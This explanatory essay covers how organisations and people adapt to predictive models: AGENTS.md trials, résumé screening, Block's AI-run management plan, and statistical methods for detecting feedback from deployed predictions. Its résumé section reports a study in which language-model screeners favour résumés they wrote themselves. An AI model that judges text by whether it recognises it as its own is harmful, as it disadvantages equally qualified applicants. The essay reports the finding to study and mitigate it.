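### Files that explain a codebase to an agent

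Many teams now write instructions specifically for agents, usually in a text file called AGENTS.md that is kept with the code. It describes how the project is laid out, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. This directly makes the codebase more model-legible, and it may also help new employees.

According to Rojas, new repositories with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits (saved changes) as those without one. GitHub calls this a correlation, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) notes that the comparison doesn't show that the file caused the gap. Busy teams are more likely to set up an agent, and agents save changes often. The number of commits also doesn't show whether the software got better.

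Two trials in early 2026 tested the files more directly, and their results seem to conflict. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues had an agent work on tasks from 124 pull requests in ten repositories, with and without the file. With the file, the median running time was about 29 per cent lower and the agent produced about 17 per cent less text, while it seemed to complete tasks about as well.

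In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues used tests to check whether agents had solved real software problems. Instruction files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by about 3 per cent on average and raised the cost by more than 20 per cent. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by about 4 per cent, but also raised the cost. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files than the task needed.

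The trials used different tasks and agents, and only the second focused on whether the solutions worked. The files' contents probably matter too. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted a project's other documentation, the generated files became helpful, which suggests they had mostly repeated what the agent could already find. An AGENTS.md file seems most likely to be worth having if it is short and contains facts not written down elsewhere.

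People may work hard to make things readable to a model and gain little from it. If the file does not help the agent, the team has changed its habits because of the system, but this does not count as drift toward the model, because the system's inputs are no easier to read. Neither trial examined whether teams also restructure the code itself to suit agents.

### Résumés that match the screening model

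In hiring, the people who adapt to the model are mostly outside the organisation. Many employers use language models to screen applications, and many applicants use language models to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a screening model favours its own writing.

Xu and colleagues started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI was common. Each language model wrote its own version of a résumé's opening summary, so the candidate's experience and qualifications stayed the same. The model then compared its version with the human one, or with another model's, and picked the stronger candidate. They also controlled for writing quality, since a model might choose its own summary simply because it was clearer.

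The major models favoured their own summaries over human ones, with a bias above 65 per cent even after the controls for quality, on a scale where zero means no preference. Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

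These numbers describe models' choices in an experiment, so they do not measure how often real employers reject people for this reason. An employer may use the model only to extract facts from a résumé, or may have a recruiter read everything. The controls for quality also depend on how well anyone can measure the quality of a summary.

Applicants complete the feedback loop only through several further steps, which the experiment did not measure. They first have to learn that model-written résumés do better. They do not need to know which model an employer uses, since the most popular one is a reasonable guess. As more applicants use it, its prose fills the shortlists and the files of successful employees. If the employer later trains a screening tool on those files, the tool may learn to associate such résumés with good employees. Recruiters may also come to see the style as normal and find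 a plainly written résumé careless.

The practice could spread even if applicants gain nothing from it in the end. Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 places on a shortlist, and those who use the employer's model are 60 per cent more likely to get one.

| Applicants who use the model | Chance for a user | Chance for a non-user |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| 20 of 100 | 28.6% | 17.9% |
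| 80 of 100 | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| All | 20% | – |

At every stage, each applicant does better by using the model. Once everyone uses it, they all have the same chance they started with, but the employer receives a hundred résumés in one style. That could be harmless, or even an improvement, because a preference for that style can no longer affect who gets through. It would be harmful if the rewriting removed details that used to distinguish candidates, such as an odd career change that a human writer would have explained.

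An employer can check for this bias before applicants adapt to it. It can have the screening model rewrite résumés from before the tool was introduced, without altering the facts, and see whether the rankings change. Xu and colleagues more than halved the bias with simple measures that made it harder for a model to favour text it recognised as its own, so an employer that finds the bias may not have to abandon the tool. To find out whether applicants are adapting, the employer can check whether the wording of applications has grown more similar from year to year. Growing similarity would show that applicants were using the same tools, but not that they were doing so to please the screening model.

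### Block's plan for a readable company

Most organisations become readable to models gradually, but Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced a plan to make itself readable to them. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha, an investor on its board, set out the idea in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026).

Dorsey and Botha argue that hierarchies exist mainly to carry information. A manager knows what a team is doing, passes that knowledge up and brings decisions back down. They propose to replace the hierarchy with a "company world model", an AI system that tracks what people are building, what is delaying them and where resources are going. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, designs and code already leave machine-readable records. A second model would describe customers, using the company's transaction data.

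Under the plan, Block would have no permanent layer of middle managers. Some employees would build and run things as specialists, others would take charge of a particular problem for a limited time, and "player-coaches" would develop other people while still doing technical work. Dorsey and Botha accept that people notice things the model cannot detect, such as whether colleagues trust one another. They want employees to supply that judgement where the system meets the outside world.

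The plan gives people strong reasons to make their work visible to the model. If the model's picture determines who gets resources, an employee who settles a dispute over coffee has an incentive to write it up, or to spend the afternoon on something that leaves a better record. In an ordinary company, a manager who had heard about the dispute could tell their own boss. This incentive is an inference from the design, and the essay includes no measurements of it. The plan might still work well, because managers also filter what they pass on, and someone three levels down may be glad to have a record that does not depend on the boss's memory.

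The same concern applies to Block's products. Dorsey and Botha suggest that when the system tries to assemble a product for a customer and a component is missing, the company can learn from the failure what to build next. This is a sensible way to find gaps that the system can detect, but the system would never try to meet a need that does not appear in anyone's transactions, so no failure would occur. For example, a café owner who keeps a paper list of regulars' debts might want help with it, but Block would have no data suggesting this.

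Dorsey and Botha report no results in the essay. They say the change is at an early stage and expect parts of it to break before they work. The company's later accounts would be a poor test, because Block had announced in February 2026 that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. If gross profit stayed the same, that cut would raise gross profit per employee by about two thirds, even if the world model helped no one. A better test would compare, before and after the change, how quickly problems reached someone who could fix them, including problems that came to light outside the recorded channels.

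### The effort of being readable

In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) call the effort of making oneself readable to a system *legibility work*. They built an assistant called SpotMe that watches someone explore a page of charts, listens to what the person says and tracks the mouse and keyboard. Every 15 seconds it can stay silent, ask whether the person wants help, or offer help directly. Sixteen people used it in sessions of about 90 minutes, examined a log of what it had detected and why it had acted or stayed silent, and then chose what it could observe in future. The researchers then interviewed them.

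Two of the 16 changed their behaviour so that SpotMe could interpret it. One highlighted text on purpose, knowing that the system tracked clicks, and the other started to ask leading questions. Three more said what they would do if SpotMe lost one of its sources of information. One of them expected to click and scroll more deliberately if SpotMe had no audio from her, and found the idea a little tiring.

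This is a small result, and Khan and colleagues present it cautiously. The participants were not doing their own jobs, and they had to think aloud while SpotMe used their speech as evidence. All of them saw the log before choosing their settings, so the study cannot show that seeing it caused anyone to adapt.

Still, the study suggests a problem with making AI systems more transparent, because showing people what a system observes helps them judge its decisions but also teaches them how to perform for it. They may not learn to do that well. Five participants could see what SpotMe had recorded but did not understand how it had inferred, for example, that they were confused. An employee in that position knows which actions the system records but not which of them matter, and may spend time on all of them.

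Khan and colleagues point out that clicks and spoken remarks are also part of how people think. If an analyst starts highlighting figures so that an assistant will notice them, the highlights no longer mark only what she found interesting. A company's status reports can similarly change from notes for colleagues into input for software. This loss does not show up in the system's accuracy, which may well improve.

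### Signs to look for

One sign is that people stop doing work that leaves no record. The system's own data cannot show this, so a reviewer needs other sources. Employees who were there before the system arrived can list the unrecorded work they used to do, such as phoning a nervous customer or helping a new colleague, and say who does it now. Phone bills, travel claims and interviews with former employees can support their memories. A rise in recorded activity does not show that people are doing more work, because someone who now opens a ticket for a problem they used to solve with a phone call creates more data for the same amount of work.

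Another change is that people refuse exceptions or stop asking for them. To detect this, a reviewer needs to know how many exceptions people request as well as how many the organisation grants. For example, a firm might have received 40 unusual requests a month and granted 30, but now grant only five. If it still receives 40, staff are turning people away. If it receives only six, customers may have learned not to ask, or their needs may have changed. Staff may also disguise exceptions by entering them under the nearest standard category so that the software will accept them. If the bakery's staff entered a wedding cake as forty ordinary cakes, the forecast would still look sensible, even if the baker had to work all night. A reviewer can look for disguised exceptions by comparing a sample of supposedly standard cases with the original emails.

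When people choose tools because a model supports them, they may have recorded the reason. Griffiths suggests that developers look back at their last three technology decisions and ask how much AI support influenced them. She offers this as advice for choosing better, but it works equally well as an audit. For each decision, the reviewer should ask what the team would have chosen if the model had handled every option equally well. If the team would have chosen the same tool, the model made no difference. Otherwise, the team should repeat the comparison with its current model and better prompts. The tool's advantage may already be gone, since the model that influenced the decision may be out of use within a year, while a library can stay in an application for ten.

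## Testing for the effect by varying recommendations at random

A drop in requests for exceptions may show that an organisation has changed since it adopted a recommender, but it does not show that the recommender caused the change. Comparing cases that received different recommendations does not show this either, because the recommendation depended on the case.

Under the recruitment firm's stable model, high scorers have a pass rate 28.6 points above that of low scorers. Experience accounts for 20 of those points and the scores account for the other 8.6, but the firm cannot work out this split from its records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that when a model always gives identical cases the same score, even unlimited data from that model cannot in general separate the effect of the score from the effect of the case.

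If similar recruits receive different scores by chance, any systematic difference in how they fare must come from the scores. The evidence covers only scores that similar recruits had some chance of receiving, so small random changes help predict the effect of a small revision to the model but not of replacing it entirely.

### Adding noise to live predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) introduces a test for feedback in systems already in use. The test suits companies where one team's software feeds into another's and nobody knows every route by which a model's predictions could affect its inputs. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a web search has commercial intent, using the cost of ad clicks as one input. If the team that serves ads starts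 using these predictions, it may fetch more ads for searches the model rates highly. Competition between advertisers then pushes up the cost of a click, and the model rates those searches even higher.

Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between the system's next prediction and the one it would have made if nobody had seen the current one. In the simplest version, feedback is proportional to the published prediction, and the test has three steps:

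1. For each case, compute the prediction ŷₜ and draw a small random number νₜ, the noise.
2. Publish ŷₜ + νₜ, and store both parts.
3. When the system makes its next prediction for the same case, ŷₜ₊₁, fit a straight line that relates it to the noise.

The slope of the line is the estimated strength of the feedback:

β = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, νₜ) / Var(νₜ).

The noise is unrelated to the season, the customers or anything else that might change the next prediction. It can affect that prediction only through people or software that used the published number.

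Suppose a vendor's tool makes 10,000 forecasts of a shop's weekly bread sales, and β is 0.2. Raising a forecast by 10 loaves then raises the following week's forecast by 2, perhaps because the shop bakes more and so sells more. The standard error of the estimate is roughly

SD(ŷₜ₊₁) / (SD(νₜ) × √n),

where SD is the standard deviation and n the number of forecasts. If forecasts vary across shops with a standard deviation of 200 loaves, and the noise has one of 20, the standard error is 0.1 and the feedback is barely detectable. But most of that variation is between large and small shops, which the current forecast already reflects. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract what the current forecast would lead one to expect. If that leaves a standard deviation of 50, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the feedback is unmistakable.

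Real feedback may not follow a straight line. A team might, for example, act only on predictions above some cutoff. For the general case, let f(y) be the amount that publishing y adds to the next prediction. The analyst publishes noisy predictions as before, then fits a smooth curve μ that gives the average next prediction for each value of the current one. The last step is to find the f that best fits

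ŷₜ₊₁ − μ(ŷₜ) = f(ŷₜ + νₜ) − f̄(ŷₜ) + random error,

where f̄(ŷₜ) is the average of f(ŷₜ + νₜ) over all the noise that the analyst might have drawn. If two shops both had a raw forecast of 500 loaves, but one saw 520 and the other 470, the average difference between such shops a week later estimates f(520) − f(470). Only differences appear in the equation, so the method cannot detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount. It also assumes that the effect of a published prediction does not depend on what the next prediction would otherwise have been.

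Wager and colleagues tried the method on about 100,000 records from a classifier in use at a search engine. They added artificial feedback to past data, and the method recovered the general shape of that feedback even though it broke the assumption just described. Because the feedback was artificial, this tested the statistical method and did not measure how much feedback the real search engine had.

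Adding more noise makes the estimate of the feedback more precise but makes the predictions worse in the meantime. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions in which they estimated the feedback and subtracted it. An intermediate amount of noise worked best. With very little noise, the early corrections were no better than ignoring the feedback, and with a lot, the noise itself spoiled the predictions.

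An analyst can also relate the noise to outcomes instead of later predictions. For the recruitment firm, the slope from regressing review results on the noise would estimate the score's influence (0.3 in the earlier example). The estimate would hold even if experience had become more valuable in the meantime, a possibility that comparing two retrainings could not rule out.

Small random changes to recommendations are unlikely to reproduce a large reorganisation, though. A forecast that was 3 per cent higher in some randomly chosen weeks would hardly have changed the bakery manager's mind about irregular orders.

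### Assigning predictions at random before deployment

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that an organisation can run before it has trained a model at all. It applies to yes-or-no predictions with yes-or-no outcomes:

1. For each new case, toss a fair coin to decide which prediction the staff will see.
2. Let them act on it as they would on a real one, and wait for the outcome.
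3. Count the outcomes in each group and compare them with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what equal outcome rates would produce. A statistic above 3.841 counts as a detection, and if the predictions have no effect this happens 5 per cent of the time.

Let α₀ and α₁ be the outcome rates under the two predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl calculate the number of cases needed in each group as

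N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

For rates of 30 and 40 per cent, the first bracket is 1.4 − 0.49 = 0.91 and the second is 0.02, so N is about 175. For rates of 30 and 32 per cent, N is about 4,100, so detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes more than twenty times as many cases.

An organisation that used N, the minimum Gower-Winter and Krempl give for reliable detection, would miss the effect about half the time. They derived the formula for N by calculating the chi-squared statistic from the average expected counts and setting it equal to the critical value. Actual counts vary around the average, so the statistic falls below the critical value in about half of trials.

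Trial designers usually ask for 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [α₀(1 − α₀) + α₁(1 − α₁)] / (α₀ − α₁)².

This roughly doubles the number of cases.

| Outcome rates | Cases per group, 2026 formula | Cases per group, 80% power |
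|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 175 | 353 |
| 30% and 35% | 674 | 1,374 |
| 30% and 32% | 4,108 | 8,391 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with a given number of cases. A firm with 350 recruits per group could probably detect a ten-point difference but would usually miss a two-point difference. The firm should work out this limit before the trial and report it with the result, because a trial that finds no effect may have had little chance of detecting one.

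The test can also miss an effect that differs between kinds of case. Suppose a high score raised the pass rate of experienced recruits by ten points and lowered that of an equal number of inexperienced recruits by ten, perhaps because they were given work they could not yet do. Recruits given high scores would then have the same overall pass rate as the others. The test can therefore show that predictions matter, but it cannot rule out an effect. The firm could test experienced and inexperienced recruits separately if it planned to do so in advance and had enough of each.

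Staff may also ignore a random recommendation that contradicts what they can see. If a manager dismisses a low score for an obviously excellent recruit, the trial will underestimate how much a real model's believable scores would influence decisions.

### What the clothing data showed

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on real data from the Open Bandit Dataset, which Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, 2020) collected during a week in 2019 on ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. The method requires randomly assigned predictions, and for some visitors the site chose and placed the recommended items at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found an effect for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87).

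An item's position on a page is a poor stand-in for a prediction, so the case study provides little evidence about how often predictions change outcomes. It is more useful for showing that a test can miss the effect even in a large sample. When Gower-Winter and Krempl drew repeated samples from the men's data, they detected the effect in only 9 per cent of samples with N = 10,000 and 52 per cent with N = 100,000.

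They put the click rate at about 0.05 per cent, but Saito and colleagues report 0.51 per cent for randomly chosen men's items, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. At the higher rate, the effect is a difference of about 0.06 percentage points, and the 2026 formula gives a required sample of somewhat more than 100,000 cases per group. The formula should produce a detection rate near one half.

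### Randomising teams instead of cases

A recommender that changes a procedure usually changes it for everyone in a team. The bakery, for example, cannot randomise by customer whether it keeps spare staff on a Saturday. A company with many branches can instead choose at random which branches see the recommendations. It should still run the tool in the other branches, with its recommendations hidden, so that it has predictions for both groups.

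Cases from one team tend to resemble each other because they share a manager and a neighbourhood, so 50 cases from one team carry less information than 50 from 50 teams. Statisticians measure the resemblance by the *intracluster correlation*, ρ, which is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between teams. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain the standard correction, which multiplies the number of cases by

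1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per team. With 50 cases per team and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Detecting a difference between 30 and 40 per cent with 80 per cent power then takes 353 × 3.45, or about 1,218 cases in each arm of the trial. That is 25 teams per arm and 50 in all.

The number of teams needed depends heavily on ρ, which the company may not know in advance. Naqvi and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.10 as typical values in their field. At 0.01 the trial needs 11 teams per arm, and at 0.10 it needs 42. Past records from the same branches are the best source for an estimate of ρ. Rutterford and colleagues add that unequal team sizes increase the number of teams needed, and that adjusting for each team's pre-trial results can reduce it.

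Collecting more cases from each team helps little. With 500 cases per team instead of 50, the trial would still need 19 teams per arm, and even unlimited cases would not bring the number below 18. A company with ten branches cannot run this trial unless it expects a much larger effect or its branches are unusually alike.

### Testing which way the organisation moves

The chi-squared test shows that predictions change outcomes, but not whether outcomes move toward the prediction or away from it. The direction is easy to see in a trial with randomly assigned predictions. For example, outcomes move toward the prediction if recruits labelled as likely to pass do pass more often, and away from it if pupils labelled as likely to drop out graduate more often because the label brings them extra help.

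This still leaves open whether the organisation benefits. In the recruitment example, half of all recruits pass regardless of which scores the firm uses. To find out how the scores affect the firm as a whole, the firm has to compare teams that use them with teams that don't, on a measure of success it chose before the trial.

Suppose a chain of 60 bakeries shows the scheduling tool's recommendations to 30 managers and hides them from the other 30, who draw up their own rotas. After a year, it finds the following averages:

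| | Recommendations shown | Recommendations hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 5% | 8.5% |
| Large orders accepted, as a share of requests | 10% | 90% |
| Weekly profit per bakery | $9,600 | $10,000 |

If these differences are too large to be due to chance, the tool has moved demand closer to the steady demand it assumes, and this has cost the chain money.

The chain must calculate forecast errors for both groups with the same frozen copy of the model. Otherwise retraining could lower the error in one group without any change in the bakeries. The chain also has to log the requests that managers turn down.

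Profit usually varies more than forecast error, so a trial large enough to detect the drift may be too small to detect the harm. If the profits in the table had a margin of error of $900, the chain would know that the tool had changed its bakeries but not whether the change was good. It should then report the range of effects on profit that are consistent with the data, and not call the change harmless just because the difference was not statistically significant.

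### When one group affects the other

If a bakery that follows the tool turns down a wedding cake order, the couple may go to another branch of the chain where the tool is hidden. This will appear in the trial as a loss for one group and a gain for the other, although the chain as a whole has lost nothing. Randomising whole towns instead of single branches would largely prevent this, but would leave fewer units to randomise. Managers who move between branches or compare notes make the two groups more alike, which leads the trial to understate the difference the tool makes.

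Shared training data can also carry effects from one group to the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a trial in which a large recommender system used a new algorithm that promoted recent content in some countries and kept the old algorithm in others. Both algorithms learned from the same data. In the countries with the old algorithm, people whose viewing had overlapped with that of the treated countries before the trial also engaged more with recent content.

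Spillover of this kind can make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses algorithms that learn which items to recommend by trying them. An algorithm that always recommends the current favourite learns little by itself, but in a trial with shared data it benefits from the other algorithm's experiments without having to recommend items that may do worse. Li and colleagues suggest tracking overall results as the company gives the apparent winner a larger share of users. If results get worse, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm.

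Giving each group its own copy of the model, trained only on that group's data, prevents this leak. Brennan and colleagues warn that each copy then has less data and may perform worse, perhaps unequally if the groups differ in size. Freezing the model for the whole trial is simpler, but it also removes any drift that comes from retraining, so measuring the complete loop requires separate copies that keep learning.

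Some platforms switch everyone back and forth between versions instead of splitting them into two groups. This is a bad way to study organisational change, because customers who left during one period may not return in the next.

### Effects slower than the trial

Short trials can badly underestimate effects that depend on habits. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long trial would have suggested. Outcomes can also settle at different speeds. In another Pandora experiment, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months,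 while the effect on listening took more than a year.

Effects can also fade. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) simulates a product change that increases clicks in the first week but has almost no effect on them in the long run. The change also drives some users away, a loss that would not show up in clicks measured only among the remaining users.

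Introducing the tool to branches at different times can help show whether its effect has settled. If one randomly chosen set of branches adopts it in January and another in April, the company can compare them in July, after six months and three months of use. Both sets face the same weather and economy, so a systematic difference suggests that the effect is still developing. Similar results are weaker evidence that it has settled, because some consequences may not have begun. For example, a caterer who has lost a wedding-cake supplier might not look for a new one until the following spring.

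### When random variation is acceptable

Adding noise to predictions about web searches harms few people. Chamandy and colleagues recommend doing it without telling the other engineering teams, who would otherwise use the raw predictions. The same secrecy would be hard to defend if the predictions affected someone's job or medical care. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that randomising credit scores would mean charging applicants random interest rates, which lending regulations do not allow.

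Between these extremes, an organisation can limit the variation to choices that a competent person might have made anyway. It could randomise recommendations only for applicants whose scores are close to the cutoff, or vary staffing by one person without going below a safe minimum. It can tell employees that a trial is under way without saying which recommendations it has altered. A company that has to introduce a tool in stages can randomise the order in which branches get it. This deprives nobody of anything they would otherwise have had.

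The size of the trial also matters ethically. If it is too small, people are exposed to altered recommendations and researchers probably learn nothing. If it is larger than necessary, each extra team may expose dozens more people. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of cases, it may be wrong to deploy a model in that setting unless some other method can detect the effect. That is a reasonable rule for palliative care, one of their examples, where a prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to stop trying to cure them. It would be too strict for a bakery's rota, because the company can watch for losses and reverse most decisions within weeks.

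## Looking for the effect when nothing can be randomised

Many reviewers cannot run the randomised tests just described. The law may forbid them, the organisation may have too few teams, or the system may have been in use everywhere for years. Reviewers must then rely on records, and a vendor is likely to offer the system's accuracy record first.

### Why good accuracy is no reassurance

The airline's forecast error fell to zero while its revenue also fell, and the same can happen in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours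 respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When it treated everyone, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived. Without treatment, still 60 of the slow group survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. After the hospital adopts the model and stops treating the fast group, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and 20 more patients die.

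Accuracy can also fall because a system is helping people. If staff used to help nobody and now help the people at highest risk, as in the school districts, a lower AUC is a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out whether a rise or a fall in AUC is good in each case, but only for a simple setting where everyone used to get the same treatment, the model adds one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same.

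Calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a 40 per cent chance, the outcome happens in 40 per cent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated after deployment, it has not changed any decision in a way that affected outcomes. The hospital's model fails this check because it predicts 40 per cent survival for the fast group, but only 20 per cent survive. The check works only on the original model, since retraining would correct the prediction to 20 per cent.

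Once the hospital has retrained, even much stricter checks may find nothing wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor can influence outcomes and still pass every test in a large collection chosen in advance. Let x be the information about a case, p the prediction and y the outcome. Each test is a function c(x, p) that gives some cases more weight than others, and the predictor passes if

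|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For example, a test might give a weight of 1 to women over 50 with a prediction above 0.7 and a weight of 0 to everyone else, which checks whether predictions for that group are right on average. For yes-or-no outcomes, passing means that a matching set of computer tests cannot tell the real outcomes from fake ones drawn at random with the predicted probabilities.

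The theorem requires only that predictions don't change the information x, though they may change outcomes, that outcomes lie within a fixed range, and that the predictor can choose at random among several versions of itself. People may respond in any way, including with sudden jumps at a cutoff. Known training methods find such a predictor, and its error on the tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n records.

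If outcomes are yes-or-no, and the tests include one for each model in a comparison group and one for the predictor's own predictions, the result also implies that the predictor is performatively stable to within 2ε relative to that group. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures guarantees stability even when predictions also change x, but it does not guarantee that the predictions pass the tests.

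Predictions that pass these tests can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the prediction p is 0.5 or less, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. A predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a value just above it is right on average, and passes every test whose weights change smoothly with p. Its squared error is about 0.25, the same as predicting 50 per cent for a coin toss. If it always predicted 0, the event would happen one time in a hundred and the error would be 0.01, but this would steer the outcome in a way that might not suit the people concerned. The tests compare predictions only with what happened, so they can't show a reviewer what would have happened under a different prediction.

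### Early users who behave unlike everyone else

Organisations often test a system on a small group before they extend it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far a model's error on the people it learned from can differ from its error on the wider population when both may respond to predictions. In the worst case, the people it learned from behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. If a navigation company tried out a new model in San Francisco, for example, drivers there might follow its predictions while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area acted against them. The proof allows for this case but does not show that it is common.

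Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their result with German employment records. About 3 per cent (1,816) of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. On these figures, a model's log loss on all job seekers would exceed its log loss on the sample by at most 0.3, with 95 per cent confidence. That is a large margin, since always predicting 50 per cent gives a log loss of 0.69. Of the 0.3, 0.01 allows for sampling error and 0.29 for people's responses, even though only 3 per cent of the sample had changed.

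This is only a guarantee about how bad things could get. The records contain no past predictions, so nobody can tell how many of the 1,816 changes a prediction caused. In a second, partly simulated exercise with 41,585 job seekers, Rodemann and colleagues assigned job training to between 1 and 50 per cent of them and assumed that it always worked. The guarantee weakened as more people received training, so an agency that helps more of its clients learns less from them about the people it has not yet reached.

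Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the first model, fitted before anyone responded, and using each later round of data to estimate how many people respond. The estimate applies to the rest of the population only if early users are typical. Branches that volunteered for a pilot may well follow recommendations more closely than branches that are required to use the system.

### Using variation that is already in the records

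Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call their method *predicting from predictions*. The analyst trains a second model that predicts the outcome from two inputs, the features of the case and the prediction that staff saw. Changing the second input then gives an estimate of what would have happened under a different prediction. The method only works if the organisation logged its predictions and the records contain something that separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of the case. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three things that can separate them.

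The first is chance, such as an outage that leaves some managers without scores for a week, or random measurement error in an input. The analyst has to assume that the accident affected outcomes only through the predictions. If outages mostly hit old, badly run branches, the analyst will wrongly attribute the branches' other problems to the missing scores.

A difference in complexity between the score and the direct effect of its inputs can also help. Suppose a recruit's result is 0.5x + 0.3ŷ, where x is years of experience and the score ŷ is x². The records then show the curve 0.5x + 0.3x². If the analyst assumes that experience by itself has a straight-line effect, they can attribute the curvature to the score and estimate its effect as 0.3. But if experience by itself has a curved effect, they will wrongly attribute that curvature to the score too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think it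 reasonable to expect such differences in complexity, because modern models are often more complex than the relationships they describe. The assumption is still hard to defend in a particular case, because the analyst cannot check it with the same records.

Cutoffs are usually the best of the three. If managers give better assignments to recruits who score 60 or more, recruits who score 59 and 61 are nearly alike but get different assignments. If 61 per cent of recruits just below the cutoff pass their review and 68 per cent of those just above it do, the better assignments raise the pass rate by about 7 percentage points. This assumes that nothing else, such as a signing bonus, changes at 60, and that managers don't raise favoured recruits' scores to get them past the cutoff. The estimate applies only near the cutoff. Extending it to a recruit who scored 20 means also assuming that better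 assignments help everyone equally.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on US census data with simulated responses to predictions. It worked when any of the three conditions held. When none did, the second model performed worse with the logged prediction than without it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an application to a school early-warning system.

The method also assumes that predictions do not change which cases arrive or what they are like. It would have missed the bakery's drift, because the tool changed the orders.

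### Comparing sites

To detect a change in the cases, an analyst can compare sites that adopted the system at different times. A before-and-after comparison at one site is weak evidence because, as van Amsterdam and colleagues warn, other policies and general trends may have changed over the same period. Sites that have not yet adopted the system show roughly how the cases would have changed without it.

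Suppose 20 bakeries adopted the scheduling tool in one year and another 20 adopted it the next. During the first year, irregular orders fell from 30 to 15 per cent of sales at the early adopters, and from 28 to 24 per cent at the others. The early adopters lost 15 points and the others 4, so the estimated effect is a loss of 11 points. This assumes that the early adopters would also have lost 4 points without the tool, which would be more believable if several years of earlier records showed the two groups moving together. The assumption would fail if managers had bought the tool because their irregular orders were already disappearing.

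The comparison becomes misleading once the second group has adopted the tool. If the tool removes 5 points a year for several years, both groups lose 5 points in the second year, and the difference between their losses is zero. An analyst should therefore compare new adopters only with sites that are still waiting or that never adopted.

Sites that have not adopted the recommender provide a baseline until they do, but they usually have a reason for refusing. A bakery that mostly sells wedding cakes, for example, has little use for a tool that assumes steady demand. The analyst can compare adopters with the refusers whose earlier sales were most similar, but must assume that the two groups do not also differ in something unrecorded, such as the manager's ambition. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review a more deliberate version, in which an organisation permanently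 keeps part of the population outside the model's influence. They point out the ethical problem of withholding a recommended treatment from patients to collect data.

### Scoring an old model on new data

If the organisation has kept a copy of its first model, the analyst can run it on each new set of records without letting anyone see the results. This frozen copy cannot learn, so any change in its error must come from the cases. The total change in the system's error then splits into two parts:

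[error of current model on new records − error of old model on new records]
\+ [error of old model on new records − error of old model on old records].

The first part is the improvement in the model. The second is how much easier or harder the cases have become for the old model.

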